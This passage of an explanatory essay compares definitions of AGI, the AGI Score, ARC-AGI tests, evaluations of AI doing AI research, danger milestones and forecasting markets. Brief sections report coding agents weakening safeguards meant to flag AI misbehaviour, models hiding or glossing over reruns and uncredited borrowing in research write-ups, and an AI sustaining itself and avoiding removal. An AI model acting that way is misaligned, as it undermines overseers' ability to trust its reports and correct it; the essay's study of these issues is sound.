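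The list also has a gap because it comes from tests designed to measure differences between people. Psychologists have little use for a question that everyone answers correctly, so these tests tend to leave out what nearly every adult can do, including tasks like those in *Humanity's First Exam* that a strong model can still fail. A checklist can include such tasks without any theory of factors, but someone has to identify them first.

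## Is AGI the ability to learn or the skills already acquired?

A list of passed tests shows what a system can do, but not how it acquired those skills or whether it could learn one that isn't on the list. This seldom matters for people, because an adult with many skills must have learned them, but it matters a great deal for machines, and AI researchers have long disagreed about it. Chollet compares two old definitions. Marvin Minsky defined AI in 1968 as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy's definition, as later paraphrased, was making machines do tasks that they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for. A machine with a stored procedure for every existing job would satisfy Minsky's definition but not McCarthy's.

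Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) state in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* that if two agents become equally good at a new task, the one that needed less experience and less built-in knowledge is more intelligent. Chollet concludes from this learning view that the only skill that demonstrates intelligence in a machine is acquiring new skills across a broad range of tasks.

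The competence view starts from what a system can do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, argue that a definition should "focus on capabilities, not processes". They grade a general system by how it compares with people on most non-physical tasks:

| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | General systems in September 2023 |
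|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | None |

"Skilled" means that the comparison group for writing English, say, includes only people who are literate and fluent in it.

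Morris and colleagues consider competence, but they also call the ability to learn new skills essential to generality, because no developer can prepare a system for every possible use. They leave open whether a system must pass tests of learning to reach a given level. Depending on the answer, a system that matched the best tenth of professionals at everything except learning could be an Expert AGI or no AGI at all.

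### A machine that looks up its answers

The standard objection to judging intelligence by performance alone is still a machine described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981). A person could type only finitely many conversations in an hour. In the thought experiment, a huge team of programmers lists all those in which one party always responds sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next line. When the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

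The machine Block imagines could talk sensibly for an hour about anything, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that the games look brilliant even though the man contributes nothing to them.

The list would also include conversations in which the judge explains a new card game and the machine then plays it correctly, so the machine would appear to learn. In principle, a one-hour test of learning can therefore be fooled just as a test of knowledge can. Chollet's formula avoids this problem by counting everything in the list as prior knowledge, but a tester can do that only by looking inside the machine.

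Block's example shows that sensible answers don't guarantee intelligence, but it doesn't show that learning is what the machine lacks. He says only that it lacks a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps related to general principles of problem solving and learning, and that he wishes he could say more. He also doesn't require a machine to think as people do, since he would still call Martians intelligent if they turned out to process information very differently from us. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence.

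We learn much less about real AI systems from this example than about definitions. If the judge could choose among just 1,000 sentences at each turn, a 20-turn conversation could go in 10⁶⁰ ways. No language model has room to store replies to all of them, so a model that copes with an unfamiliar conversation must be working out its replies somehow. AI models have also refuted a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as the newsletter writer Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and nobody could have stored that result in advance because nobody knew it.

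### The claim that AGI is already here

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they assess evidence in three tiers. The lowest is roughly what a Turing test requires, such as basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make. They judged that the leading models had reached the lower two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

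They also argue that general intelligence doesn't require efficient learning. The philosophy site Daily Nous reports in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that, according to the comment, a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good a player as one who took a single year.

This is true of chess, but it doesn't settle the question for general intelligence. If both players now take up Go, which neither has played, the one who mastered chess in a year is more likely to master it quickly. That matters for a definition that covers tasks nobody has yet thought of. The philosopher Elisa Freschi objects on Daily Nous that the comparison also understates the gap, since a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the data that a language model needs.

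The four researchers could accept the point about Go without giving up their position. They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do, and learning an unfamiliar game or job is one of those tasks. A competence test that included it would partly be a test of learning. There would still be disagreement about whether a system loses credit for the enormous amount of data it needed beforehand, and whether learning is one item among many or a requirement.

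Some critics think the definition shifts during the argument. On Daily Nous, Daniel Story notes that the definition refers to what humans can do, yet the comment dismisses the demand for a body as bias in favor of humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to a slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". On Leiter Reports, another philosophy site, a commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) compares the argument to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, noting that it moves like a bird, and announcing that we have achieved flight. This commenter would compare a machine with a person who has the same energy and space.

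In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we can explain language models' behavior without any appeal to intelligence, because we know they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. We don't fully understand how human minds produce their behavior. To establish AGI, he would want behavior that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for. It is hard to see how any machine could meet that standard, because everything a machine does comes from its mechanism.

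The description "predicts the next piece of text" fits both a model that writes nonsense and one that proves theorems, so it explains very little about why a particular answer is right.

### Learning in a conversation, in notes and in the weights

One of the three places a language model can learn is its context, the text it is currently processing. If a user writes that a "blicket" is a blue cube and later asks what color a blicket is, the model answers correctly even if the word never appeared in its training data. Researchers have traced part of this ability to small circuits called induction heads. When a word recurs, these circuits find its earlier occurrence and make whatever followed it more likely to follow again. A commenter on Leiter Reports cites this work against the view that models only blend examples from their training. Learning in context doesn't change the weights, the numbers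 that training adjusts, so the model doesn't retain what it learned after the conversation ends.

External notes last longer. A model can write down that a client wants invoices in euros and read the note a month later. Notes work well for facts and procedures, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging when a customer is about to lose patience. They also take up context space each time the model reads them.

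Training can also change the model's weights. The model can then use what it learned without being given it again, but the new training may damage what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning means learning one thing after another without losing the earlier ones. An experiment typically trains a network on task A, then on task B, and tests it again on A. Suppose it scores 90% on A at first and 50% after learning B, while a network trained on both tasks at once scores 88% on A. The 88% is the upper bound, and the 38-point gap is the accuracy lost by learning in sequence.

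*HYBRID DIALECTIC* reproduces the abstract of a talk by the computer scientist Bing Liu, who describes a further obstacle to learning tasks in sequence. A network that learns to tell cats from dogs, and later foxes from wolves, has never had to tell a dog from a wolf. Liu reports that his group's recent methods reach the upper bound, while earlier methods often fell far short of it.

Recent experiments show large gains from learning during a test. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled once it could keep its reasoning between moves, which is learning in context. The small network tested on ARC-AGI-1 improved fivefold by training on the test puzzles' own examples and generating many candidate answers, and part of that gain came from changes in its weights. But neither experiment measured what the system still knew weeks later or what it had lost in the meantime. The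 AGI Score's delayed memory tasks come closer to measuring this, and GPT-5 failed all of them.

It is also unclear which system should count as the learner. Another commenter on Leiter Reports asks why we should treat GPT-4 and GPT-5, or two conversations with the same model, as separate beings. If the system is one conversation, it learns quickly but soon ends. If it is a company's whole series of models, its learning continues across releases, because each can train on what people wrote since the last one, but engineers do much of the work.

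### A newborn and a model that forgets

A newborn can do almost nothing and will learn almost everything. A language model without notes has the reverse profile, with vast knowledge and no way to add to it permanently. The definitions treat them very differently:

| Definition | Newborn | Model that forgets after each conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Credit for all the reward it will earn over its life | Loses reward wherever an early clue matters much later |
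| Chollet's efficiency | High, if it learns each task from little data | No penalty for forgetting a task once the evaluation is over |
| AGI Score | Close to 0% | At most 90% |
| Levels of AGI | Below the lowest human standard | Depends on whether tests of learning are compulsory |

Universal intelligence measures results, whether the skill behind them was learned or built in. In an environment that gives a reward of 0.01 for the right action in each of 100 cycles, an agent built to know the action scores 1.00, while one that takes ten cycles to discover it scores 0.90. Chollet's measure can reverse that order, because the knowledge built into the first agent counts against it. But his formula treats each task separately, so it does not directly reward a system for keeping what it learned on one task and using it on the next.

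The AGI Score counts both learning ability and acquired skill, but it gives more weight to acquired skill. A brilliant learner who had never been to school could lose up to 30 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, while a system that can't store anything new loses only 10.

### Intelligence or achievement?

Psychologists make a related distinction for people between intelligence, achievement and expertise. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal, through perception and thought in people and through algorithms in machines. Achievement is what someone has attained in a domain through instruction or practice, such as passing a bar exam. Expertise is mastery after very extensive practice.

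Practice can greatly improve a skill without making a person more intelligent. Adults can typically repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Two students trained for roughly 250 hours and reached 68 and 82 digits, and one of them later reached 106. In another study, training people to remember digits did not help them remember letters. People who took a difficult test of Raven's matrices three times, about 45 days apart, solved roughly two more of its 36 puzzles on each retake. Later studies attribute such gains to familiarity and better test-taking strategy rather than better reasoning.

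By this standard, a model trained on thousands of matrices shows achievement when it solves another one. Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that the evidence was stronger for artificial achievement and expertise than for artificial intelligence.

Gignac and Szodorai, however, disagree with Chollet. For them, intelligence is about solving unfamiliar problems, even if the solver remembers nothing of it the next day. Learning efficiency is only one of 17 broad abilities in the version of CHC theory they use, and some signs of intelligence involve no learning at all. In one task, a person sees two lines for a few hundredths of a second and says which is longer. People who need less time to see the difference tend to do better on complex mental tests (the correlation between viewing time and ability is about −0.50).

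Their 2024 verdict now looks out of date, because AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before, and a problem without a known answer is about as novel as a goal can be. Critics can still question how novel the methods were. In February 2026, a commenter on Leiter Reports who had looked at AI-assisted solutions to several problems posed by Erdős thought they mostly applied known techniques. But that was before the year's biggest results, and most human mathematicians also work mainly with known techniques.

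Gignac and Szodorai define AGI more unusually, as whatever AI systems' scores on different tests have in common. The analogy is with *g*, which researchers have also found in dogs, deer and orangutans. On that definition, AGI has nothing to do with reaching a human level, and nobody can say whether a single model has it.

### What would count as evidence

If AGI means competence, there is a good case that today's strongest systems qualify, and the remaining work is to look for tasks they can't do. Morris and colleagues say that a tester can rule out a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Failure to remember last week's work would count if it made the system fail at such a task.

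If AGI is the ability to learn, the evidence has changed quickly. In July 2026 Alberto took Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 as a sign that AGI was still far off, and wrote that there could be no AGI until models had mastered every version of the test. He also noticed that Sol usually worked out how a game functioned but then failed at memory and planning. He expected models to master the test by the end of the year, and GPT-6 Astra did so in September with a harness that preserved its reasoning.

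The AGI roadmap of 2012 already called for systems that keep learning over a long existence, so asking now for learning that lasts for months is mostly not a case of redefining intelligence as AI improves, though it may look like one. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes that habit.

A direct test would put a system in an unfamiliar job for several months, alongside a new employee with the same instructions and freedom to take notes. Suppose the system handles 70% of cases correctly throughout, while the employee starts at 40%, improves steadily to 85% by week 12 and stays there. The system averages higher over the first 12 weeks (70% to about 63%), but the employee averages higher over a full year (about 80% to 70%). The testers would also have to check whether the system could still do its earlier work and whether anyone had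 retrained it during the test.

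## Do intelligence scores show when AI becomes transformative or dangerous?

A system could pass a months-long trial at an unfamiliar job and still cost too much to employ. Another could fail the trial and still be able to break into a power company's computers. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for both cases. They write that the AGI Score does not directly predict automation or how fast AI spreads through the economy. They also refuse to equate AGI with profit, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. They define six other kinds of AI that matter strategically and note that such systems can arrive before or after AGI:

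| Milestone | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out complex cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids or banks |
| Self-Sustaining AI | Run on its own indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence |
| Recursive AI | Do all the work of AI research and produce much more advanced AI without human input |
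| Superintelligence | Greatly outperform people at virtually every mental task of interest |
| Replacement AI | Do almost every task better and more cheaply than people, so that human labor has no economic value |

The definition of Replacement AI includes physical work, which the AGI Score leaves out. Recursive AI could lead to superintelligence, because human researchers would no longer limit the pace of progress.

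### Dangerous with a low score, harmless with a high one

A system that handles text perfectly but cannot see, hear or store long-term memories could score at most 62% on the AGI Score. It would lose 10 points for each of those three abilities and another 8 for the working-memory tasks that use sound or pictures. It might still be a Cyberwarfare AI, because attacks on computer networks consist mostly of text, such as commands, code and the replies of other machines. A Self-Sustaining AI may need even less ability. Computer worms already copy themselves from machine to machine without any reasoning, and a program that could also pay for its own servers and avoid removal might sustain itself even if it scored zero in music and geometry.

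An AGI Score of 100% describes a highly proficient, well-educated adult. Few such adults could design a dangerous virus, and the score excludes that kind of specialized know-how by design. An AGI might still be more dangerous than any one of them because its owner could run thousands of copies at once, and the score doesn't account for the number of copies.

An intelligence score also doesn't reflect what a system costs to use. Suppose two systems both score 100%, but one costs $200 for work that takes a person an hour and the other costs $2. An employer who pays staff $50 an hour would replace them only with the second.

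In 2026, general scores barely reflected a sharp improvement on a cyberattack test. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), both models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run with their safeguards off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Breaking into one simulated network is much less than a campaign against a country's power grid, so neither model has been shown to be a Cyberwarfare AI. Yet Astra and Sol are level on the Artificial Analysis index. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, Astra scores 166 and Sol 162, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

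A modest gain in reliability can sharply raise a model's success rate on a task with many steps. If an attack takes 30 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole attack about 4% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 74% of the time. Real attackers can often retry a failed step, which makes the change less abrupt.

ARC-AGI-3 did show a large jump between the same two models, even with the same harness. Working out a game without instructions is somewhat like probing an unfamiliar network, so a test of exploration may track this danger better than an average of many benchmarks. This is only a guess, because there are so few models to compare.

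### How much AI research can AI do?

AI companies publish figures on their own progress toward Recursive AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's research. These agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main results. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help an estimated 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On four- to eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

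OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. Suppose the agents' success rates stay at 60% on routine tasks and 10% on hard ones. If routine tasks grow from 25% to 70% of what researchers delegate, the overall success rate doubles from 22.5% to 45% although the agents are no better. The bias could also run the other way, since researchers who come to trust the agents may give them harder work. So the reported doubling is reasonable evidence that the agents improved, but a poor measure of how much.

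Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A single score for the agent would not help a manager decide which of these jobs to delegate.

In the same report, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents. The question was hypothetical, and the researchers work for the company that makes the agents. Still, they put this high a value on agents that fail at more than half of such tasks when left alone. AI can evidently become important to an industry long before it can work without people.

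Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test that covers a whole research project. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each, without internet access, and asked them to invent a new way of improving a model after pretraining. It compared their work with a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

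Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when the testers compared scores at similar running times. Fable 5's method produced no gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method more likely to look good by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model) but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out.

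Two newer models had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without acknowledging it, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Astra needed fewer moves than most people to learn an unfamiliar game, yet it could not fully reproduce a published technique whose details it seemed to remember, which suggests that carrying out ideas is an obstacle as well as coming up with them.

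The test used a single paper, and a different one might have suited the models better. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating its own research, but that recent models do far better than those of a year ago would have. Their result is compatible with OpenAI's figures, because the OpenAI agents worked on pieces of research that a person had already chosen and defined. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* criticizes most benchmarks of AI research for using tasks defined in this way. Agents now make progress on narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify, but much research doesn't consist of such tasks.

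### What each kind of score leaves out

In Legg and Hutter's formula, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. A real power grid's control system would take vastly more than 100 bits to describe. Even if it took only 100, going from no control over it to complete control would raise an agent's universal intelligence by at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The agent could gain far more by getting slightly better at a trivial guessing game. The idea behind the formula, an ability to achieve goals in many environments, is close to what worries people about advanced AI, but the weights depend on program length and not on human interests.

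Chollet's measure discounts skill that comes from prior knowledge. A model that absorbed thousands of published software flaws during pretraining would score low for exploiting one of them, but a hospital that has not updated its computers is just as vulnerable. CompressARC, the tiny network that starts each puzzle from nothing, is arguably a more efficient learner but poses no threat. Efficiency matters more for Recursive AI, which has to find methods that are not in its training data, but even there the ARC-AGI tests are now of limited use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, and a test with scores at or near its maximum cannot show whether the next model is more capable or more dangerous.

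Tests built on human abilities have a ceiling by design. GPT-5 earned all 10 mathematics points on the AGI Score in 2025, so GPT-6 Astra could not score higher, even though OpenAI says it has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Google DeepMind's framework has the same limit, because the best a system can do is outperform all of the volunteers.

Leaving out physical work matters most when judging AI's effect on the economy. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which he defines as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He notes that this definition excludes most jobs, where using a computer is one task among many. A pharmacist, for example, also reassures worried customers, checks deliveries and notices when a regular patient looks ill.

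All of these definitions measure ability, but danger also depends on what a system tends to do and what people allow it to do. EconoTimes reports that, according to OpenAI, two of the company's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. A system with a modest score and access to such safeguards could do more damage than a high-scoring one that can only answer questions. Intelligence scores were never meant to cover a system's tendencies or permissions, which is one more reason not to read them as measures of risk.

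### Does general ability predict practical ability?

Defenders of general scores can reply that an indirect measure may still be a good predictor. Among people, *g* predicts job performance, even though it is measured partly with tasks that employers don't need done, such as completing grids of shapes. AI models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. If this correlation extended to paid work, a general score would be an easily obtained early sign of economic effects.

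Epoch AI's tests on its own work partly support this view. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the organization gave six models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. They were also the top two models on the ECI at the time.

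The overall score was less useful for choosing between Astra and Fable 5.1. Lee reports that Astra led overall by 166 to 164 and set a record in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. The two tied on Epoch's own tasks. A firm choosing a model for programming would have done better to look at the software engineering score.

No one could have worked out from the index how far the models were from doing the job. Hong and colleagues write that a person who submitted the same work would have had every task rejected or sent back for revision. They also warn that 65% does not mean 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The whole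 experiment depended on catching this mistake, as a competent colleague would have done.

The newer models Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the employee standard in Hong's November test, although they held the top two places on the ECI at the time.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than in real work. Designers often set a benchmark's difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than what people can do. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models for the test. The comparison with *g* is weak for the same reasons. A job applicant's score on a reasoning test is informative partly because the applicant has not spent years practicing for it.

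Usefulness to an employer may also rise in steps. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Until a model is that reliable, someone has to check and repair everything it makes. Two models could therefore have nearly the same general score while only one saves an employer much time on a given task.

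The Epoch results suggest that a general score can help identify the strongest models but not show whether they are good enough for the work. The evidence comes from one research organization and a handful of models, which is too little to estimate how strongly general scores and performance at work are related. Models that lead on most benchmarks could also lead at work because the same few companies spend the most on every part of development.

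### Is AGI a milestone at all?

In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that any definition of AGI marks a turning point. They argue that if AGI were so momentous, it should be obvious when someone has built it. In their view, reaching AGI would not suddenly change AI systems or their effects, and a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarizes their position: meaningful effects will depend on long-term diffusion, the gradual spread of a technology into everyday use, rather than on sudden breakthroughs.

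The economic part of this argument has held up well. Jensen Huang declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but Astra's work at Epoch was still not acceptable, and Epoch is handing over tasks one at a time as models become good enough at each.

The argument is weaker for deliberate harm. A hospital may need years to reorganize around a new tool, but a criminal group that obtains a model able to break into well-defended networks can use it the same week. The jump from Sol to Astra on AISI's test was sudden. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the jump was in one particular ability, and that a government could act on that ability, for instance by checking a model's safeguards before release, whether or not anyone called Astra an AGI. Recursive AI would be a more serious problem for their argument if it arrived, because it could speed up the technology itself.

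Google DeepMind researchers have moved somewhat closer to their position. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* for measuring a model's uneven strengths and weaknesses, and say these profiles would be directly useful for safety and governance.

For Recursive AI, the alternative to an intelligence score is to track research tasks directly. Epoch AI has drawn up a first list of more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The last few tasks matter far more than their share of the list, because the work left to humans limits the speedup. If AI instantly did 80 hours of a 100-hour project, the project would still take 20 hours, a fivefold speedup. If it did 95 hours, the speedup would be twentyfold. Human researchers would stop setting the pace only if AI did all 100.

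OpenAI has proposed that AI companies publish indicators of this kind, but they may not be easy to produce. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation organization METR, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Owen and Bye, for example, found the models' write-ups so misleading that they had to check every result.

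## Can any of these definitions settle a forecasting question?

Forecasters have to agree on what would count as a yes before they can disagree usefully about its probability. In practice, a question needs:

- a quantity that someone can measure, such as a percentage score;
- a fixed version of the test, including its scoring rules and harness;
- a named grader, whose published result counts;
- a date;
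- rules for disputes, for example about what happens if the grader changes the test.

The question "Will a model score at least 85% on ARC-AGI-3 before October 2026?" specifies a quantity, a test and a date, but not a harness. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which makes the answer no, and 99.9% with the adapter, which makes it yes. Adding "according to ARC Prize" would not help, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes scores from both harnesses.

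The choice of harness can determine whether the same forecast scores well or badly. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A 20% forecast on the question would get a penalty of 0.04 if the outcome were no and 0.64 if it were yes.

### How the definitions compare

Any question can have a date, so the table covers the other four requirements.

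| Definition | Measurable quantity | Fixed version | Named grader | Rules for disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | No, nobody can compute it | No, it depends on the reference machine | None | None |
| Chollet's formula | No, nobody can compute it | No, the tester picks the tasks and thresholds | None | None |
| ARC-AGI tests | Yes, a percentage | Numbered versions, but two harnesses and changing scoring rules | ARC Prize | A public testing policy |
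| Generality metrics | Yes, once someone picks tasks and a difficulty scale | No standard set of tasks | None | None |
| Competency roadmaps | Partly, since judges decide what counts as covering an area | No, the scenarios vary on purpose | None | None |
| AGI Score | Yes, 0% to 100% | A fixed task list, but testers choose the questions | Anyone | None |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Yes, ten percentiles | Not yet | An independent auditor, not yet named | None |

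The ARC-AGI tests are the closest to ready for use. ARC Prize publishes its testing policy so that outsiders can audit its methods, but a question writer still has to choose the harness.

Some of the other definitions could support a forecasting question with extra work. The AIQ test, an approximation of universal intelligence, produces a number, but its original experiment included no people, so it gave no human-level score to compare against. A question about generality would need to set a minimum capability, because a very weak program can count as perfectly general. A question based on the roadmap would work better with a single scenario than with the whole list. For example, it could ask whether a robot will make coffee in at least eight of ten homes that a named judge picks at random.

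### Bets on the ARC tests

Most public questions about ARC-AGI are on Manifold, a site where anyone can write a question and bet play money on it, with the price of a bet serving as a probability. One question, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, concerned a track of ARC-AGI-1 that allowed commercial models, and its creator limited running costs to roughly $10,000. OpenAI's o3 passed 85% in December 2024, but a trader pointed out that it had cost far more than the limit, and the option for a result before 2025 resolved no. The creator had admitted not knowing how to treat a private model with no public price.

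Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts without betting, had a similar question, *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024). It was still open in November 2025, with an estimate of June 2026, so o3's result had evidently not met its criteria either.

Several questions about ARC-AGI-2 were about the annual contest rather than AI in general. The creator of Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* counted only the winner of the contest's top prize, whose entry had to be open source and run on about $50 of computing. The winner scored 24%, and the question resolved no. One trader had worried that the title and description did not match. Another later asked whether the question would reopen for GPT-5.2, although commercial models had never been eligible.

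Polymarket users bet real money on whether any team would score 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by November 3, 2025. The trade-tracking site Struct shows $135,000 in volume, with late bets on "no" costing more than 99 cents for a possible $1 payout. Although the question covered any team, in effect only contest entries could qualify, because the private puzzles never pass through commercial companies' servers.

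The forecasting site Good Judgment Open wrote more careful rules for its question on the winning score. A disqualified entry would not count, and the closing date would move if the organizers postponed the deadline.

Using a prize as a proxy for a score is also risky, because the prize's rules can change. One Manifold question resolves yes if ARC Prize awards any part of its grand prize before 2027. The question's background section describes the prize as a reward for reaching 85% on ARC-AGI-2. But ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* explains that 2026 is the test's last year in the contest, so the grand prize will go to the top score. A winning score of 40% would therefore have resolved the question yes. Four teams passed 85%, so the change made no difference this time.

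Forecasters have disagreed even about what counts as a "model". In February 2026 a company called Confluence Labs announced a score of 97.9% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which it achieved by running Google's Gemini inside its own software. The creator of the Manifold market *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* then ruled that general-purpose software such as Claude Code was allowed, but software built for ARC was not. A trader who had bet on yes sold and complained that the creator had changed the question. Another objected that Claude Code also runs several copies of a model in parallel, which made the distinction hard to draw. The creator conceded that the ruling might be mistaken.

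ARC Prize changed the scoring of ARC-AGI-3 in April 2026, a few weeks after launch. The human baseline for each level changed from the second-best tester to the median tester, and the cap on a level's credit rose from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives luck as one reason, since in at least one level an early choice could make it impossible to finish in the fewest possible actions. The net effect was about half a percentage point.

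Manifold's market *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* was already open by then. Its creator wanted to keep the original rules but could not recalculate the scores, because ARC Prize does not publish results for the private games. The creator was "pretty annoyed" but adopted the new rules. In June, traders gave a 52% chance that a model would reach 50% before 2027. Astra reached 50% in September with either harness, so neither the scoring change nor the choice of harness affects the answer.

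Traders on the Manifold question *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* debated whether software written by outsiders should count. The creator feared that the question would become a race to submit a harness for verification. One trader answered that nobody could define such software objectively and that the company behind the model should get the credit regardless.

### What is a human score?

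The creator of the Manifold market *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* promised to resolve it yes if a model scored at or above the human baseline, as judged by the test's makers. In May the price implied a 16% chance. Under the original rules, the human baseline was 100%, which was also the maximum score. One trader finished a game in 469 actions, fewer than the baseline of 577, but scored only 76.6% because fast levels could not offset a couple of slow ones.

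Astra's results support three different answers. ARC Prize, which makes the test, wrote in September that Astra had surpassed the human baseline in action efficiency, which sounds like a yes. If the baseline is a total score of 100%, Astra missed it by a tenth of a point, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached it in November, but only with the adapter. If "human" means the average person, the closest available figure is OpenAI's estimate of 48% on the easier public games, and Astra scored higher than that with both harnesses.

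Another question, Manifold's *Google DeepMind announces a model that outperforms humans on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, avoided the problem by setting the human level at 60%, the average person's score. ARC Prize, however, describes people as able to solve every puzzle in the test.

### Forecasts made with the AGI Score

At least one clear forecast uses the AGI Score. In an October 2025 AI Frontiers essay, Adam Khoja, one of the definition's co-authors, gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He repeated these figures with more confidence in a later AI Frontiers newsletter, after newer models came out.

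In their essay, Khoja and Laura Hiscott sort the missing abilities by how large an advance each needs. Most need only ordinary engineering. Long-term memory storage needs what they call a standard breakthrough, about as large as the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. They think none of the abilities requires an advance as large as the transformer.

One of their examples is a spatial reasoning test on which GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 scored 70.8% and people average 88.9%. The two models came out 15 months apart, so at the same rate of progress the remaining gap would close in about ten months. The estimate for memory depends on a judgment about how soon a breakthrough will come, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero and there is no trend to extend.

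Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses the same threshold. Its creator explained that "by" means "before", so a release in July 2027 would not count for the 2027 option. Khoja's "end of 2028" therefore corresponds to the market's 2029 option, which stood at 30% in December 2025, against Khoja's 50%. The 2028 option stood at 19%, so comparing Khoja's forecast with that option would have made the disagreement look much larger. The market had only 11 traders, so its prices are weak evidence of what forecasters generally believe.

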